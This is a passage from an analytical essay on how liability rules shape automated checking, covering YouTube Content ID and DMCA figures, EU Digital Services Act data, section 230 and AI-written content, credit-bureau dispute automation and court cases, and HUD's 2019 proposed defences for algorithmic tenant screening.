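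That loop has since grown much larger. Google Search received more than 5 billion removal requests in 2025, up from 250,000 in a year a decade and a half earlier, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. Many concerned pages that Google had never listed. Van der Sar reports in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* that these made up most of the addresses from the largest sender in November 2026. Removing a link that Google doesn't have harms nobody, but a sender that had to pay for its mistakes would presumably check the index first.

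### Content ID

YouTube's Content ID does more than section 512 requires. Rights holders supply reference recordings, and software compares uploads with them. When it finds a match, the system blocks the video, tracks its audience or directs its advertising revenue to the rights holder, depending on what the rights holder has chosen in advance. YouTube launched the system in 2007, the year Viacom sued it for $1 billion over users' uploads.

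TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that Content ID made 2.5 billion claims that year, or about 80 a second. If a person spent one minute on each, YouTube would need about 21,000 full-time reviewers. No plausible liability rule would make it hire that many, but a stricter rule might lead it to have people check a sample of the claims, or the matches most likely to be wrong.

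Uploaders disputed 0.51% of those claims and won 67% of the disputes. YouTube has published a more detailed breakdown for the second half of 2023:

| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,016,137,305 | |
| Claims disputed | 4,180,335 | 0.41% of claims |
| Disputes the uploader won | 2,775,188 | 66% of disputes |
| Lost disputes the uploader appealed | 84,665 | 6% of lost disputes |
| All appeals, including some made without a dispute | 179,008 | |
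| Appeals the uploader won | 97,175 | 54% of appeals |

YouTube cites the low dispute rate and high success rate as signs that the process works, but neither number measures accuracy. The rights holder decides the dispute, and the uploader wins by default if the rights holder doesn't answer within 30 days, so uploaders may win some disputes over valid claims. An undisputed claim may also be wrong. The uploader may not think a few dollars of advertising revenue is worth the trouble, or may fear a strike on the channel, which can follow if the rights holder answers an appeal with a formal removal request. The repeat-infringer rule makes strikes dangerous, so even a user with a good case may give up. That could explain why 94% of those who lost a dispute went no further, even though more than half of appeals succeeded.

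YouTube's handling of formal notices is also lopsided. In the same six months, it removed the video in response to 86% of the requests made through its public web form. It forwarded only 21% of counter-notices to the complainant, and rejected most of the others as incomplete or lacking a proper reason. This is what one would expect from a host that risks more by restoring a video than by removing it, although it may only mean that users are worse than copyright owners at filling in legal forms.

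Still, YouTube rejected nearly 13% of web-form requests as abusive or invalid, so it was doing some checking that its legal exposure can't easily explain. It has commercial reasons to check, since creators supply the videos it sells advertising against and may leave if rivals can remove their work at will. YouTube also limits who can use Content ID and can withdraw that access. Attempted abuse was more than ten times as common through the open web form as through its restricted removal tools. This could be because YouTube selects trustworthy users for those tools, or because people behave better when they could lose access.

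Money is also a large part of why YouTube uses Content ID. In 2025 rights holders chose to take the advertising revenue in more than 90% of cases, and by the end of 2024 they had earned over $12 billion from the system. Content ID began under the threat of a lawsuit, but it has become a way of selling licences, and YouTube would probably keep it even if the threat disappeared.

### Figures from Europe

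Unlike under section 230, a host can lose its protection under the European Union's Digital Services Act if it knows about illegal content and fails to act, much as under section 512. The Act also makes platforms explain each restriction to the user, send a record of it to a public database and hear appeals. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion records from 367 platforms for a six-month period ending around September 2026. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

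That figure is less reliable than it looks. Maynard's *DSA Transparency Database*, an independent recount of the same records, shows that a few marketplaces dominate the total. Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month, which has little to do with moderating what people say. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared 630 million records from eight social media platforms for the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own summary reports.

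| Platform | Records in the database | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91% fully automated | Its summary report shows a similar share |
| Facebook and Instagram | None fully automated | Their summary reports describe extensive automation |
| Pinterest | 99% partly automated | Its summary report says most decisions were fully automated |
| X | Almost all manual | Nearly all came on the day the user posted the content, which the researchers call implausible |

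The platforms also reported how accurate their automated systems were. Facebook said 96% of the items its system flagged broke the rules, but the system caught only 52% of the items that did. YouTube's reported catch rate was 0.15% for violations in users' content and 99.96% for those in advertisements. A system that caught only 0.15% of violations would be nearly useless, so YouTube probably calculated the two figures differently.

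Appeals give a better idea of how often platforms make wrong decisions. Over two years, users in the EU appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Outside dispute bodies, which reviewed over 1,800 cases involving Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People appeal when they think they have a good case, so the error rate for all decisions should be much lower. Still, a duty to hear appeals seems to produce some checking that platforms would not otherwise do, although it happens after the user has lost the post or account.

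### Did immunity encourage moderation or carelessness?

Defenders of section 230 say that it made large-scale moderation possible, because a platform liable for every post it reviewed would review none or delete anything controversial. For example, a service afraid of libel suits would have deleted the posts accusing Stratton Oakmont of fraud, which were broadly true. The firm's executives later pleaded guilty to fraud.

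The Commission also reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms rather than the law. But those terms usually ban illegal content too, and Trujillo and colleagues found that LinkedIn and Pinterest record a post that breaks both the law and their rules as a breach of their rules. The figure therefore doesn't establish that platforms moderate mainly for commercial reasons, which would support the defenders, or show how much moderation would continue without legal pressure.

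Critics say that immunity removed platforms' reason to prevent harm that doesn't hurt their business. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend used fake profiles on the dating app Grindr to send a stream of strangers expecting sex to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick and others complained to Grindr dozens of times. Herrick then sued, arguing that the app lacked basic safety features, and in 2019 the Second Circuit held that section 230 barred most of the claims. Because of this immunity, no court weighed the cost of blocking the profiles against the harm it would have prevented, as a court would have done under Learned Hand's test.

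The amount of automation can't settle this argument, because both sides expect a lot of it. A platform with billions of posts will automate moderation whether it faces liability for leaving bad posts up or only complaints from advertisers. Better evidence would be how accurate the automation is and whether its accuracy changes when the shield does.

A test with planted cases, like the one for hospitals, could measure this if it included both harmful and harmless posts. Suppose a platform removed 60 of 100 harmful posts and 5 of 100 harmless ones before it lost immunity. If it then removed 80 harmful posts and still 5 harmless ones, its checking would have improved, as critics predict. If it removed 80 and 25, it would only have become more willing to delete posts, as defenders fear. It might also stop reviewing posts or close the service. Craigslist closed its US personal ads in March 2018,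 days after Congress passed the exception for sex trafficking. That favours the defenders, but it is only one company, and the law also carried criminal penalties.

Comparing copyright complaints with other complaints on the same platform would also help, because it holds the size of the company constant. The complaints would need to be similar in volume and difficulty. Software can match a recording against a reference file, but no file can show whether an accusation of fraud is true, so platforms might automate copyright decisions more heavily regardless of the law.

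### Recommendation algorithms

Courts have recently been changing the shield, but not in a way that gives researchers a clean test. In 2021 TikTok's feed recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson. The video encouraged viewers to choke themselves until they fainted, and she died after trying it. The Third Circuit ruled in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that section 230 did not protect the recommendation. The Supreme Court had recently described a platform's choices about what to show as the platform's own expression, so the judges concluded that TikTok's algorithm was TikTok's own speech. They suggested that they might have ruled differently if Anderson had searched for the video.

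The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a case brought by the daughter of a victim of the 2015 church shooting in Charleston. It treated ranking posts by algorithm as part of publishing them, so section 230 barred the claims. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) defends that position. A practical argument for it is that any large platform must put posts in some order, and one that pushes dangerous videos down the list is also using a recommendation algorithm. If ranking creates liability, the platform has a motive to rank less, the same problem Prodigy faced when moderating posts exposed it to liability. But a platform can also respond by keeping doubtful videos out of children's feeds while leaving them available to anyone who searches, which seems a fairly easy precaution.

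Families of people killed in the 2022 Buffalo supermarket shooting sued several platforms for radicalizing the gunman. In November 2026, New York's highest court dismissed every claim in a badly split decision, which Goldman (2026) describes in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*. Section 230 protected Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan because the families hadn't said which features of those services were addictive. The claims against Meta, Google and Reddit failed because the gunman's decision to kill broke the chain of causation, though four of the seven judges thought the families had adequately alleged that these three companies designed addictive products. The court left open how it would rule if a user sued over harm to their own health.

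Claims of that kind have already succeeded elsewhere. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that a Los Angeles case ended in a verdict against Meta and Google for harming a young woman's mental health, and that Meta has asked the judge to throw it out under section 230, arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's content. In August 2026, Meta also asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling that let a similar state lawsuit proceed, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026).

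The same month, the Ninth Circuit made the shield less valuable even where it applies. In *California v. Meta*, it held that section 230 is a defence against liability, not a right to avoid being sued. A platform that loses an early motion to dismiss therefore can't appeal at once, and may have to go through the whole case first. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) and Cope's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) both object to the ruling. Their concern about cost is consistent with the calculation sites face over copyright notices. If defending a lawful post costs $100,000, a small site will delete it on request even if it is certain to win.

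Platforms now face different rules in Pennsylvania and Virginia, and the law is unsettled in many other states. They mostly run the same algorithm across states, so researchers can't compare users in states with and without the shield. A change in TikTok's feed after 2024 could equally be a response to regulators or bad publicity.

### When an AI moderates or writes

Platforms don't appear to lose their immunity by using AI to moderate. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* explains that in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California found no authority for the idea that they would. Section 230 thus covers a platform whether a person, a simple filter or a language model removes the post, and gives it no legal reason to prefer the most accurate method.

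Section 230 may not protect a platform for text that its own AI writes. It covers only information from someone else, and the statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. A chatbot's answer seems to come at least partly from the company that built the chatbot. Chris Cox, who co-wrote section 230 as a congressman, takes this view, according to Reason. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court hearing, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*.

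The main counterargument is that a chatbot only remixes what other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* replies that this argument should fail when the false statement did not exist until the chatbot produced it. Even an accurate remix may not qualify for immunity. Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, describes a ruling against LiveRamp, a data company that sold files on people. The court treated LiveRamp as a provider of the files because it had helped create them. Goldman dislikes the court's reasoning, which could strip protection from anyone who "shapes" content.

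The closest thing to a direct test is *Bouck v. Meta*, an advertising case decided in March 2026. A California federal court indicated that section 230 might not cover ads that a platform's own AI tools helped produce. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) warns that platforms could lose their protection for such ads if other courts agree. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) also describes courts as increasingly reluctant to dismiss generative AI cases early.

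Chatbot companies have mostly avoided asking courts to rule on whether section 230 protects them. Character.AI, which parents have sued over harm to their children, had not claimed section 230 as a defence when Fortune (2025) reported on the case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that companies avoid the defence because they can often win on safer grounds, such as that no reasonable reader would take the output as a statement of fact, and because a loss on section 230 would help every later claimant. Claimants avoid the issue too, by arguing that the chatbot is a defective product. Uncertainty about whether section 230 covers chatbots is part of the background to the new liability shields for AI.

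If courts do settle on the line between carrying text and writing it, a platform that checks its content could face more liability than one that doesn't. A search engine that copies a user's false restaurant review word for word would keep its immunity, while one that uses AI to discard suspicious reviews and summarize the rest could be liable for a mistake in the summary, even if its readers were better informed.

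## Credit reporting: limited liability and automated disputes

Credit bureaus, like online platforms, pass on information that other people supply. Section 230 lets a platform ignore a complaint, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires a bureau to investigate one. In return for this and other duties, the Act protects bureaus from most defamation suits. For most disputes, bureaus now use an automated system to ask the supplier whether the information was right.

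Three bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, dominate the US market. According to the CFPB's *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012), each had files on more than 200 million adults. About 10,000 suppliers, mostly lenders and debt collectors, sent them updates on 1.3 billion accounts a month.

### The bargain

Section 1681h(e) of the U.S. Code bars suits for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence against bureaus, their suppliers and the businesses that use credit reports if the suit is based on information the consumer learned through the Act's disclosure rules. It makes an exception for false information furnished with malice or intent to injure. Congress was giving people a right to see their files, and many would find grounds to sue in them. In *Thornton v. Equifax, Inc.* (1980), the Eighth Circuit quoted an earlier court's description of the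 protection as the "quid pro quo for full disclosure".

The protection can save companies millions of dollars. In *Cousin v. Trans Union Corporation* (2001), the Fifth Circuit threw out $4.47 million in punitive damages because no reasonable jury could have found malice or a wilful violation. Suppliers benefit too. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire dismissed a negligence claim against the retailer Tandy because the consumer had not alleged malice in that claim.

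However, the Act creates claims of its own. A bureau must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" (section 1681e(b)). If a consumer disputes an entry, the bureau must reinvestigate free of charge, normally within 30 days, and delete anything it finds wrong or cannot verify (section 1681i). A consumer can sue a careless bureau for actual losses and lawyers' fees. If the violation was wilful, the consumer can instead claim $100 to $1,000 without proving a loss, and can also seek punitive damages.

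A bureau that breaks these duties keeps its protection against defamation suits but can be sued separately under the Act, so the duties are not strictly conditions of the shield. In practice, the arrangement works much like a safe harbor, because a bureau that takes reasonable care and acts without malice faces little risk from either kind of suit.

Suppliers have a better deal under section 1681s-2 of the U.S. Code:

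| Duty | Who owes it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow reasonable procedures for accuracy | Bureau | Consumers and public agencies |
| Reinvestigate disputed entries | Bureau | Consumers and public agencies |
| Report accurate information in the first place | Supplier | Public agencies only |
| Investigate a dispute the consumer sends to the supplier | Supplier | Public agencies only |
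| Investigate a dispute the bureau forwards | Supplier | Consumers and public agencies |

A bank that carelessly reports a false debt therefore owes the consumer nothing under the Act until a bureau has forwarded a dispute and the bank has failed to investigate it properly. Many people would complain to the bank first, but someone who complains only to the bank can't sue under the Act if it ignores them. Under these rules, the risk of consumer lawsuits gives suppliers little reason to check information before sending it, and consumers are left to find the mistakes.

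### From a letter to a code

Suppose John Smith Jr. finds an unpaid credit card on his report. The card belongs to his father, who has the same name and used to share his address. John writes to the bureau and encloses proof of his date of birth.

In the process the CFPB described in 2012, a bureau employee reads the letter and chooses one or two of 29 codes, here the one for an account that isn't John's. About a third of disputes in late 2011 were of this kind. The bureau first applies its own decision rules to see whether it can settle the dispute internally, as it might if John had sent the same complaint before. Bureaus settled about 15% of disputes this way.

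The bureaus sent the other 85% of disputes to suppliers through e-OSCAR, an electronic network they own. The supplier receives a form with the code and up to 255 characters of explanation, but only 26% of the forms in 2011 included an explanation. The bureau would generally not have forwarded John's proof of age to the supplier.

The bank then compares the form with its electronic records. It has an unpaid account for a John Smith at that address, so it marks the entry as accurate. The bureau accepts the answer and tells John that the debt will stay on his report. Nobody has considered which John Smith opened the account. The CFPB warned that suppliers were likely to confirm entries that a bureau had attached to the wrong person, because the debt itself is real.

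National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB to Investigate Consumer Credit Disputes* reports that the bureaus later added a way to forward documents and that the CFPB told suppliers they must review what they receive. These changes would help John if someone at the bank read his letter and asked how old the cardholder was.

The deadline gives suppliers a stronger reason to reply to a dispute than to investigate it, because the bureau must delete the entry if they don't reply in time. Such deletions fell from 16% of disputes in 2002 to 4% in 2011. Over the same period, the share of entries that suppliers confirmed unchanged fell from 46% to 22%, while the share they modified rose from 27% to 61%. Many large suppliers automatically update the balance when a dispute arrives, whether or not they think the consumer is right, so these figures don't necessarily mean that more disputes were decided in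 consumers' favor.

A credit bureau's automated system tends to keep a disputed debt on file, because the bureau sells lenders a record of who has failed to pay, and deleting true entries makes that record less useful. A video site, by contrast, usually removes a video after a copyright complaint, because it loses little by doing so.

### How many errors there are

The CFPB's 2012 study describes two early attempts to measure errors, one by the consumer group PIRG and one funded by the bureaus' trade association. It also describes the design of a decade-long study by the FTC, which published its results at the end of 2012. In 2021 the CFPB compared the later studies with a survey by Consumer Reports.

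| Study | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| PIRG, 2004 | 25% of reports had serious errors | 154 people, including staff and their friends |
| Industry, 2011 | 0.93% of reports had corrections that raised the score by 25 points or more | Participants had no in-person help finding errors |
| FTC, 2012 | About 5% of consumers had corrections that could get them better loan terms | Now 14 years old |
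| Consumer Reports, 2021 | 11% of consumers found errors in their account information | Unrepresentative sample that probably understates errors |

The gap between the industry and FTC results is smaller than it appears, partly because the industry study counted reports, and most people have three. If each serious error appeared at only one bureau, errors in 0.93% of reports would affect nearly 2.8% of consumers. The FTC also had experts review the reports with its roughly 1,000 participants, which gave them a better chance of noticing mistakes. If the FTC's 5% figure is right, about 10 million of the 200 million people with files would be affected.

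Both studies used the dispute process to confirm errors, so mistakes in that process could have distorted their results. If the bank insisted that John owed his father's debt, the researchers would not have counted a correction. If a supplier gave in to a false dispute, they would have counted a correction where there had been no error.

### What courts count as checking

Jennifer Cushman was at college in Vermont when someone, possibly a member of her household in Philadelphia, took out three credit cards in her name and ran up about $2,400 in debt. In 1994 she told TransUnion that the cards were fraudulent. A clerk phoned two of the card companies and asked whether the name, address and social security number in their records matched those in her report. The impostor had used Cushman's details, so they matched, and TransUnion kept the debts on her report.

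TransUnion paid these clerks $7.50 an hour and expected them to complete ten investigations an hour, or 75 cents of labor per dispute. When Cushman later went to the card companies herself, a Citibank employee compared her handwriting with that on the application and saw that the application was fraudulent.

In *Cushman v. Trans Union Corp* (1997), the trial judge ruled for TransUnion without letting the jury decide. The Third Circuit reversed, holding that a bureau must go beyond "merely parroting" its supplier. How far beyond depends on whether the bureau has reason to doubt the supplier, and on how the cost of checking compares with the harm an error could do. This standard is close to Learned Hand's test in the barge case. It gives a bureau a reason to have a person handle a dispute like Cushman's, where the consumer has explained why the supplier's records would be wrong. If the bureau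 sends the supplier only a code, the supplier doesn't receive that explanation.

Courts have also required suppliers to investigate properly. In *Johnson v. MBNA* (2004), the Fourth Circuit upheld a verdict against a card issuer whose staff had checked a dispute only against its computer records, without consulting documents such as the original application.

The law limits what a credit bureau must investigate. In *DeAndrade v. Trans Union*, a borrower disputed a loan, and the bureau kept it on his report after KeyBank confirmed it. The First Circuit sided with the bureau because the borrower was challenging the loan's legal validity, which was a matter for him and the bank. In *Bibbs v. Trans Union* (2022), according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, the Third Circuit told courts to decide whether a report was inaccurate before asking whether the bureau had investigated reasonably.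 A bureau that barely looks at a dispute can therefore escape liability if the entry turns out to be accurate. This is normal in negligence law, and a bureau that doesn't know in advance which entries are accurate still has some reason to investigate.

Even a weak investigation may be enough to make a lawsuit difficult. After a 2020 ruling against TransUnion, *Court Emphasizes CRAs Must Reinvestigate Disputed Inquiries*, an article by defence lawyers in the National Law Review, advised that a bureau is in a "much better position" defending a poor reinvestigation than explaining why it never did one. This is sensible legal advice, but a bureau could follow it by adding only a nominal review.

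### Matching terrorists by name

TransUnion offered businesses an alert for customers on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It compared only first and last names. In 2005 the alert appeared on a report that a car dealer bought about Sandra Cortez, who was born in May 1944. The woman on the list, Sandra Quintero Cortes, was born in June 1971.

Cortez disputed the alert four times. TransUnion told her the alert wasn't on her report but kept sending it to dealers. One of its managers testified that the company's policy was not to investigate these alerts unless the consumer sued. After Cortez sued, TransUnion blocked the alert from her report.

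In *Cortez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2010), the Third Circuit found ample evidence of carelessness because TransUnion could have compared the dates of birth. The court also rejected TransUnion's argument that its contracts made dealers solely responsible for acting on a match. The jury had awarded Cortez $800,000, which the trial judge cut to $150,000.

That apparently did not lead TransUnion to change the product. In February 2011, a Nissan dealer in California refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because TransUnion had matched his name to the same list. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar letters from TransUnion over about seven months. The jury awarded them $60 million, and an appeals court reduced this to $40 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021).

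In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court then removed most of the class from the case. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of these people to other businesses during those months, and the justices ruled that only they had suffered a concrete harm from its careless matching. The alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's files. Split evenly across the whole class, $40 million would have been about $4,900 per person. At that rate, the total for 1,853 people is about $9 million.

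Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) explains that the Court compared the harm to defamation, which requires someone to publish the false statement. Consumers must therefore show an injury that resembles defamation to use a law that largely bars them from suing for defamation.

After the TransUnion ruling, bureaus can still be made to pay for false alerts that reach a lender, which cause most of the harm. But few people will hire a lawyer over $1,000, so much of the deterrence comes from class actions. *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (2021), a post by defence lawyers on the Class Defense Blog, predicts that class actions will become much harder to bring because every member must now show concrete harm. Some cases may move to state courts, which don't have to follow the federal rule on who can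 sue.

In the Cortez and Ramirez cases, courts examined in detail how a check was done, including whether TransUnion compared birth dates. This scrutiny works slowly, as TransUnion was still matching people by name alone six years after Cortez's first complaint.

### Complaints and enforcement since 2025

The CFPB received more than 5.8 million complaints about credit and other consumer reporting in 2025, or 88% of all its complaints, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). That was nearly 40 times the total in 2019, when it received about 150,000. In a 2026 statement, the CFPB blamed much of the growth on credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools that send complaints on people's behalf. Some of these businesses dispute accurate entries in the hope of raising a client's score.

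The industry's defence is strongest on this point, because the rule that disputed information is deleted if the dispute goes unanswered rewards anyone who sends enough disputes. A bureau that had a person carefully investigate each one would spend much of its money on people who do owe the debt. The bureaus also told the CFPB in 2012 that they have trouble telling whether consumers' documents are authentic, and that codes can summarize most disputes fairly.

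But many complaints produce changes. The three big bureaus reported closing 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with non-monetary relief, such as correcting an entry, up from 1.3 million in 2024. The CFPB says companies have used this category inconsistently. Even if only a quarter of the 2025 cases were genuine corrections, that would be more than 500,000.

The bureaus' own records are hard to rely on for separating real complaints from abuse. According to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of consumers who complained about each bureau said they had already tried to fix the problem with it. Experian's records supported this at a similar rate, but Equifax confirmed only about 37% and TransUnion about 30%. People seem unlikely to lie so much more about two of the bureaus, so the difference probably comes from how each bureau keeps or interprets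 its records. Similarly, a single bureau made over 90% of the roughly 470,000 returns for suspected fraud in 2025.

Efforts to filter out abusive complaints can also block honest ones. In 2021 the bureaus started answering most complaints with administrative responses, which don't address the substance, but they reversed this in 2022. The CFPB (2023) concluded that the bureaus' policies against unmeritorious complaints had failed and harmed consumers. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) describes how bureau software now rejects batches of complaints with the same wording, and how people use ChatGPT to vary the wording and avoid rejection. A credit repair firm that uses a language model may get through this filter more easily than an honest person who copied a template.

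Public enforcement has meanwhile become less certain. In January 2025 the CFPB sued Experian, alleging that it failed to investigate disputes properly, according to Cento Law's *e-OSCAR*. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025) reports that by June, after a change in leadership, the agency had dropped at least 18 cases against various kinds of companies. In August it proposed to supervise fewer reporting companies by raising the revenue threshold from $7 million, which would mainly affect smaller firms. The uncertainty matters most for duties that only agencies can enforce, including a supplier's duty to report accurately in the first place.

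The CFPB also withdrew 67 guidance documents on May 12, 2025. One, *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), had stated that matching people by name alone is not a reasonable procedure. ClearStar's *CFPB Withdraws Several Guidance Documents for FCRA and Consumer Reporting Agencies* lists others on background screening and on what companies must show consumers from their files.

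The withdrawal didn't make name-only matching legal. The Act still requires reasonable procedures, and when the CFPB issued the opinion, its director (2021) said courts had already reached the same conclusion. NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the withdrawal notice doesn't dispute what any of the documents said. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the decision may not be final. The withdrawal could still save careless companies money. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a company does not break the Act wilfully if it follows a reasonable but mistaken reading of it, and gave weight to the lack of official guidance. Without a wilful violation, consumers can't get punitive damages and have to prove their losses.

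The CFPB currently advises consumers to dispute an error with the bureau first. It is considering letting bureaus send back complaints from people who haven't done so. This follows the order set out in the Act and should reduce abuse, but it makes consumers more dependent on the automated process.

### Did limited liability cause the automation?

The volume of disputes is a more likely cause of e-OSCAR itself than limited liability. In 2011 the bureaus handled 32 to 38 million disputed items. Paying an investigator $30 an hour (an invented figure) to spend an hour on each would have cost about $1 billion, a quarter of the bureaus' US revenue. They would have automated much of this work under almost any liability rule.

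Scale is a less convincing explanation for how little the checks accomplish. Cushman's clerk made much the same comparison by phone as the bank's computer later made through e-OSCAR, and both failed for the same reason. The bureaus could also have kept people to review the disputes that matching handles worst, claims that an account belongs to someone else. These probably made up about 10 million of the 2011 disputes. Spending fifteen minutes on each, at $30 an hour, would have cost about $75 million, or 2% of revenue. Suppliers would have had costs too, but such reviews were far from impossible.

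Liability gives bureaus enough reason to spend that money only if people sue often enough. Suppose a human check adds $10 to the cost of a dispute, and one check in ten catches an error that would cost the consumer $1,000. If the bureau had to pay only for the consumer's loss, the check would save it money when more than one victim in ten sued successfully. But the Act also makes a losing bureau pay the consumer's lawyer. If that costs $20,000, the threshold falls to about one victim in 210. Making bureaus pay winners' legal fees can therefore do much to offset weak enforcement, at least for people who can find a lawyer and prove what happened.

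As in tenant screening, the people harmed by errors are not the bureaus' customers. The customers are lenders, who want accurate reports but will probably never find out if they reject a good borrower over a false debt. Dispute rates for the companies that supply the data fit this explanation. In 2011 consumers disputed 1.06% of debt collectors' entries and 0.17% of credit card entries, although both faced the same liability rules. Card companies want to keep their customers, while collectors have less reason to care what debtors think. People also have more reason to dispute collectors' entries, which are always negative, so carelessness can't explain the whole gap.

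The effects of supervision are better evidence that the bureaus had room to improve. The CFPB began examining the bureaus in 2012, and its *Supervisory Highlights Consumer Reporting Special Edition* (2017) credits these examinations with significant advances in accuracy and in the bureaus' oversight of suppliers. The CFPB was judging its own work, and its December 2019 *Supervisory Highlights* reports new violations across the industry. Still, the bureaus made these improvements while handling an enormous volume of data, although consumers had gained no new right to sue.

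Limited liability probably had its largest effect on suppliers, who have the original records and could often prevent an error at the lowest cost. Congress gave them their current duties in 1996, but that change is not a good test of whether legal exposure improves accuracy, because the FTC's study came 16 years later and there is no comparable measurement from before the change.

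## Housing: the proposed defence for algorithmic screening

Tenant screening companies have much the same duty of accuracy as credit bureaus, but a landlord can discriminate unlawfully even with accurate records. In August 2019 HUD proposed three defences for landlords and lenders accused of discriminating with an algorithm. They are a good example of how an agency might design a liability shield for automated decisions, but none took effect, so we can't learn from them how landlords would have responded.

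### What a claimant has to prove

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bans discrimination by race, national origin, disability and several other characteristics in renting, selling and financing homes. Suppose a landlord rejects everyone with a credit score under 650, which turns away 20% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants (invented figures). The three-step test in HUD's 2013 rule would then work like this:

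1. A rejected applicant proves that the cut-off causes the disparity.
2. The landlord proves that it needs the cut-off to collect the rent. Speculation isn't enough, so the landlord needs evidence that people below 650 pay less reliably.
3. The applicant can still win by proving that looking at past rent payments would serve the same purpose with a smaller disparity.

This gives landlords two reasons to check a screening tool before anyone sues. They need evidence that it works, and they are better off finding a fairer alternative before a claimant does.

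The Supreme Court confirmed in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Act allows disparate impact claims. The case concerned how a state agency distributed tax credits for low-income housing. The Court also required claimants to show "robust causality" between a policy and the disparity. Courts disagree about how much the decision changed the law. The Second Circuit notes that the Fifth Circuit considers it more demanding than HUD's test, but the Second Circuit itself has held that a jury need not hear the phrase "robust causality".

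### Three ways to defeat a claim

HUD said its 2019 proposal was meant to bring its rule into line with that decision. Commenters had also asked for a safe harbor for algorithmic models. HUD had rejected a similar request from insurers in 2016, when it thought that defining a safe harbor precisely enough to avoid disputes about its scope was practically impossible. In 2019 it denied creating a "special exemption" for algorithms, but offered defendants three ways to defeat a claim about a model.

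| Defence | What the landlord or lender must show | What it could stop doing | How the claimant could reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | None of the model's main inputs is a substitute or close proxy for a protected characteristic, and the model predicts credit risk or something similar | Measuring whom the model rejects | An input is correlated with a protected characteristic after all |
| Third party | A recognized third party that sets industry standards makes, maintains or distributes the model; the defendant did not choose its inputs or methods and uses it as intended | Examining the model at all | The defendant's own unusual use or misuse caused the harm |
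| Validation | A neutral third party reviewed the model and found it statistically sound, accurate and free of close proxies | Its own testing, and any retesting after the review | The reviewer was not neutral, or the analysis was incomplete |

A landlord who proved any one of these three would have had a complete defence, even if the claimant had found a fairer model that predicted unpaid rent equally well. Under the 2013 test, that claimant could win at the third step. The proposal would therefore have given landlords less reason to look for fairer models.

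A defendant could also have raised the defences in a motion to dismiss, before the claimant had seen any internal documents. The Consumer Federation of America (2019) objected that the proposal's requirements for the initial complaint would make these claims virtually impossible to litigate. HUD accepted that claimants often can't know a defendant's reasons in advance, so it would have let them simply allege that a policy had no obvious legitimate purpose. That would rarely help against a tenant score, whose obvious purpose is to predict who will pay the rent.

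Another clause said that the regulations did not require or encourage anyone to collect data on race and other protected characteristics, and that courts should not hold the lack of such data against a defendant. HUD worried that landlords would adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits. But a landlord who doesn't know applicants' race can't easily tell whether a score rejects, say, 20% of one group and 45% of another.

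### Why a list of inputs is not enough

The inputs defence would have led to some checking, since somebody would have had to examine each factor in the model. Upturn (2019) objected that nobody can diagnose discriminatory effects from a model's inputs alone. An investigator would probably also need design documents, training data, code and test results.

The lawsuit against SafeRent illustrates the problem, because the claimants objected partly that its score ignored their housing vouchers, through which a public agency pays part of the rent directly to the landlord. According to Cohen Milstein's *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a summary by the claimants' lawyers, the agency's share averages over 73%. At that average, a tenant in a $2,000 apartment would owe less than $540 a month. Someone reviewing the model's inputs could approve every factor on the list without noticing that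 an important one was missing. The model might also predict unpaid rent well enough for applicants in general while overstating the risk for voucher holders.

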